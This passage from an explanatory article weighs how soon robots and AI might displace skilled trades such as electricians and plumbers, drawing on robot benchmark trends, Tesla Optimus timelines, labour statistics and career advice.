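Robots are improving quickly, though. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, rates control systems by how often each outscores another on the same test, much as chess federations rate players. For two years, the leading system's odds of beating a fixed older system doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Doubling the odds doesn't mean doubling a robot's capability, since a system that goes from 50-to-1 odds to 100-to-1 odds wins about 99% of the time instead of 98%.

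On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. If the pace since September holds for another year, Playground projects that the model will finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. Most of the recent jump came from two models released within eight days of each other, so the faster projection is based on very little history.

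Even the newest AI models can fail completely at ordinary manual work. Robots' Last Exam, a test opened to the public on 28 November, uses scenes from real jobs such as making coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for handling objects, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

### A car factory and an old house

At Mercedes, the robot handles known parts in a space that engineers can arrange for it. An electrician rewiring a 1930s house may not know where the cables run until the floorboards come up, and the old insulation may crumble when bent. New cable has to go behind plaster and through a loft where a heavy robot could fall through the ceiling. The electrician also needs to feel whether a terminal has gripped the wire, and may have to work around a family and their dog.

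Tests in simulation suggest why this variety is hard for robots. In RoboColiseum, four leading language models all did worse than a specialised robot model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four also did worse when the camera image was noisy or partly blocked, as dust and shadow would make it in a loft. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles. A robot working in an old house would meet many objects like this, and only an electrician would be there to give it such hints.

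Mistakes are also more serious when wiring a house. A factory can catch a misplaced bracket before it reaches the car. Rewiring a house might involve 200 connections, and at a 96% success rate eight would be faulty. A loose connection behind plaster can overheat and start a fire years later, so a robot would need to be far more reliable at wiring than at placing brackets.

Many places also require a licensed electrician to do or certify the work. As with accountants, that rule would protect fewer jobs if the machines became good enough for one person to sign off on the work of several.

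Builders can put the pipes and wiring into a bathroom or a wall panel at a factory, where the work is repetitive, and leave only the final connections for the site. They don't have to wait for a robot that can crawl through a loft. This suits new buildings, especially if a company puts up many of the same design, but it doesn't help much with a leak in an old one. Repair work therefore looks safer than new construction, even within the same trade.

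### Optimus and "a much longer time"

In 2021, Musk said that Tesla's Optimus robot could become "a generalized substitute for human labor over time", according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk*. That forecast could undermine what he told Rogan, because a general substitute would do plumbing too.

Tesla's Optimus robot is a long way from doing skilled trades work. On Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, Musk said deliveries to other companies would start around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or need to run around the clock (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Before then, Tesla has to improve the robot's AI and hands and make sure it doesn't wear out after a month. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and Musk pointed out that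 robots can't heal the way human skin does.

Tesla has begun producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million a year. Musk said it would take at least another year to reach that rate. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla didn't disclose how many it had made and that Musk warned against expecting large sales in 2027. Much of what tradespeople do is open-ended, and Musk said that a lot of AI work remained before Optimus would be useful for open-ended tasks, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026).

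If Musk is right that Optimus will be ready for customers at the end of 2027 and that work will become optional between 2035 and 2045, physical jobs will last another 8 to 18 years after the first deliveries. That might be "much longer" than desk jobs last, but it is shorter than a full career. Someone who starts a four-year apprenticeship in 2027 would qualify in 2031 and have at most 14 years before the work was no longer needed.

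Tesla's production plans suggest that replacing physical workers would take longer than replacing desk workers. Roughly 60 million Americans have mainly physical jobs, from cleaning to construction. If each robot ran day and night and did the work of two people, replacing these workers would take 30 million robots. The Fremont line would need 30 years at full speed to build that many, even if none wore out and Tesla sold none abroad. If each robot lasted five years, the line could never keep more than five million in use.

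Tesla is preparing a second line in Texas with a long-term goal of ten million Optimus robots a year, which would cut the 30 years to three. Musk's two forecasts can both be right only if the Texas line works roughly as planned and the robots can do far more than factory work. If Optimus keeps falling behind schedule, Musk will have been wrong about robots, but his advice about physical work will remain sound for longer than he expected.

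### Who is hiring

For now, the AI boom is creating work for the trades. *Elon Musk joins race to hire the best plumbers and engineers* (Pringle, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that more than 3,000 data centres operate in the United States and more than 1,500 are in development. All of them need wiring, and most need a lot of pipework for cooling. On 1 August, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX was hiring "exceptional engineering & skilled trades talent" for its AI computing centres. Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in the construction because his company, Nvidia, sells chips for data centres, said in January that plumbers, electricians and steelworkers could make a "great living" from it.

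Official projections are less dramatic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published these figures for the United States in 2025, and has since extended its projections to 2035:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Median yearly pay in 2024 | Projected change in jobs, 2024–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 819,000 | $62,350 | +9% |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 505,000 | $62,970 | +4% |
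| Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers | 457,000 | $51,000 | +2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,580,000 | $81,680 | +5% |
| All occupations | | $49,500 | +3% |

Electricians have clearly better prospects than the average worker. But the bureau expected jobs for accountants to grow slightly faster than jobs for plumbers, and it expected welders to do worse than average. These projections rely heavily on past trends, so they are weak evidence against Musk, who thinks AI will break those trends. They do show that demand for a trade can grow slowly even when no machine is about to take it over.

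Growth also accounts for only a small part of the demand for new workers. The bureau expected about 81,000 openings a year for electricians, and 9% growth over ten years accounts for only about 7,400 of them. Nearly all the rest come from people retiring or moving to other work. So an apprentice's chances depend less on data centres than headlines suggest, as long as employers replace the people who leave.

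### What could hurt the trades

Construction jobs depend on how many buildings are going up, so they can disappear even while the total number of buildings grows. Suppose a region builds 20 data centres a year, and each employs 100 electricians for a year during construction and five for maintenance once it is finished. If construction falls to ten a year, 1,000 electricians lose that work, while maintaining the ten new centres takes only 50. Some could move to wiring houses or factories, but they would compete with the electricians already there.

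Desk workers who lose their jobs could also compete with tradespeople for work. If 2% of the roughly 17 million Americans in clerical jobs became electricians or plumbers, the two trades would gain 340,000 workers, an increase of about a quarter. If pay fell by half a per cent for every 1% increase in workers, it would end up about 11% lower.

Displaced office workers wouldn't move into the trades quickly. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, firms can train only so many people at once, and many office workers of 50 won't want to start physically demanding work. Licensing rules also keep newcomers out. The competition would therefore affect people looking for an apprenticeship long before it affected qualified electricians, so young people would suffer first here too.

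Tradespeople also need customers who can pay. If office workers' households provide 40% of a plumber's income and start spending a quarter less on plumbing, the plumber's income falls by 10%. People will still pay to stop a leak, but they can put off a new bathroom for years. The 10 to 20% unemployment that Amodei forecasts would be bad for plumbers even if robots never did any plumbing.

AI could also reduce the need for tradespeople, even without robots. Musk told Rogan that AI would make people who work with their hands more productive, presumably by helping with tasks such as finding a fault from a photograph. As with bookkeepers, the trade would then need fewer people unless customers wanted many more repairs. Some customers will also point a phone at a dripping tap and fix it themselves with AI's help.

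### Choosing a career

Someone deciding now whether to become an electrician can be fairly confident that AI won't take over the repair work before they finish training. The best robots still fail at household tasks, and Optimus won't reach outside customers until about the end of 2027. Even a very capable robot would still have to become cheap, durable and legal to use in people's homes.

Nobody can promise an 18-year-old that a trade will last until they retire in the 2070s. The ILO's scores don't cover robots, and scores on today's robot tests have changed too much in three months to support such a long forecast. A shortage of electricians in 2026 is good evidence about the next few years of work, but weak evidence about pay in 2040.

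"Skilled trades" is also too broad a category to base a career choice on. An electrician who finds faults in old buildings is better protected from automation than a welder who makes the same joint all day. Electricians who can also work on hospitals and houses are less exposed to a fall in data-centre construction. Anyone considering an apprenticeship may want to ask local firms how much of their work is repairs, how many trainees they kept on during the last slump, and what qualified staff earn without overtime.

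How a trade compares with a desk job depends on the desk job. The median accountant still earns about $19,000 a year more than the median electrician, though an accountant usually pays for a degree while an apprentice earns a wage. Those medians cover people who already have the job, and evidence on young workers suggests that a first job has become harder to get in office occupations exposed to AI. That makes an apprenticeship more attractive than it was in 2022 for someone who would be happy in either job, but it is a much weaker reason to choose one for someone who has bad knees or dislikes working on ladders.
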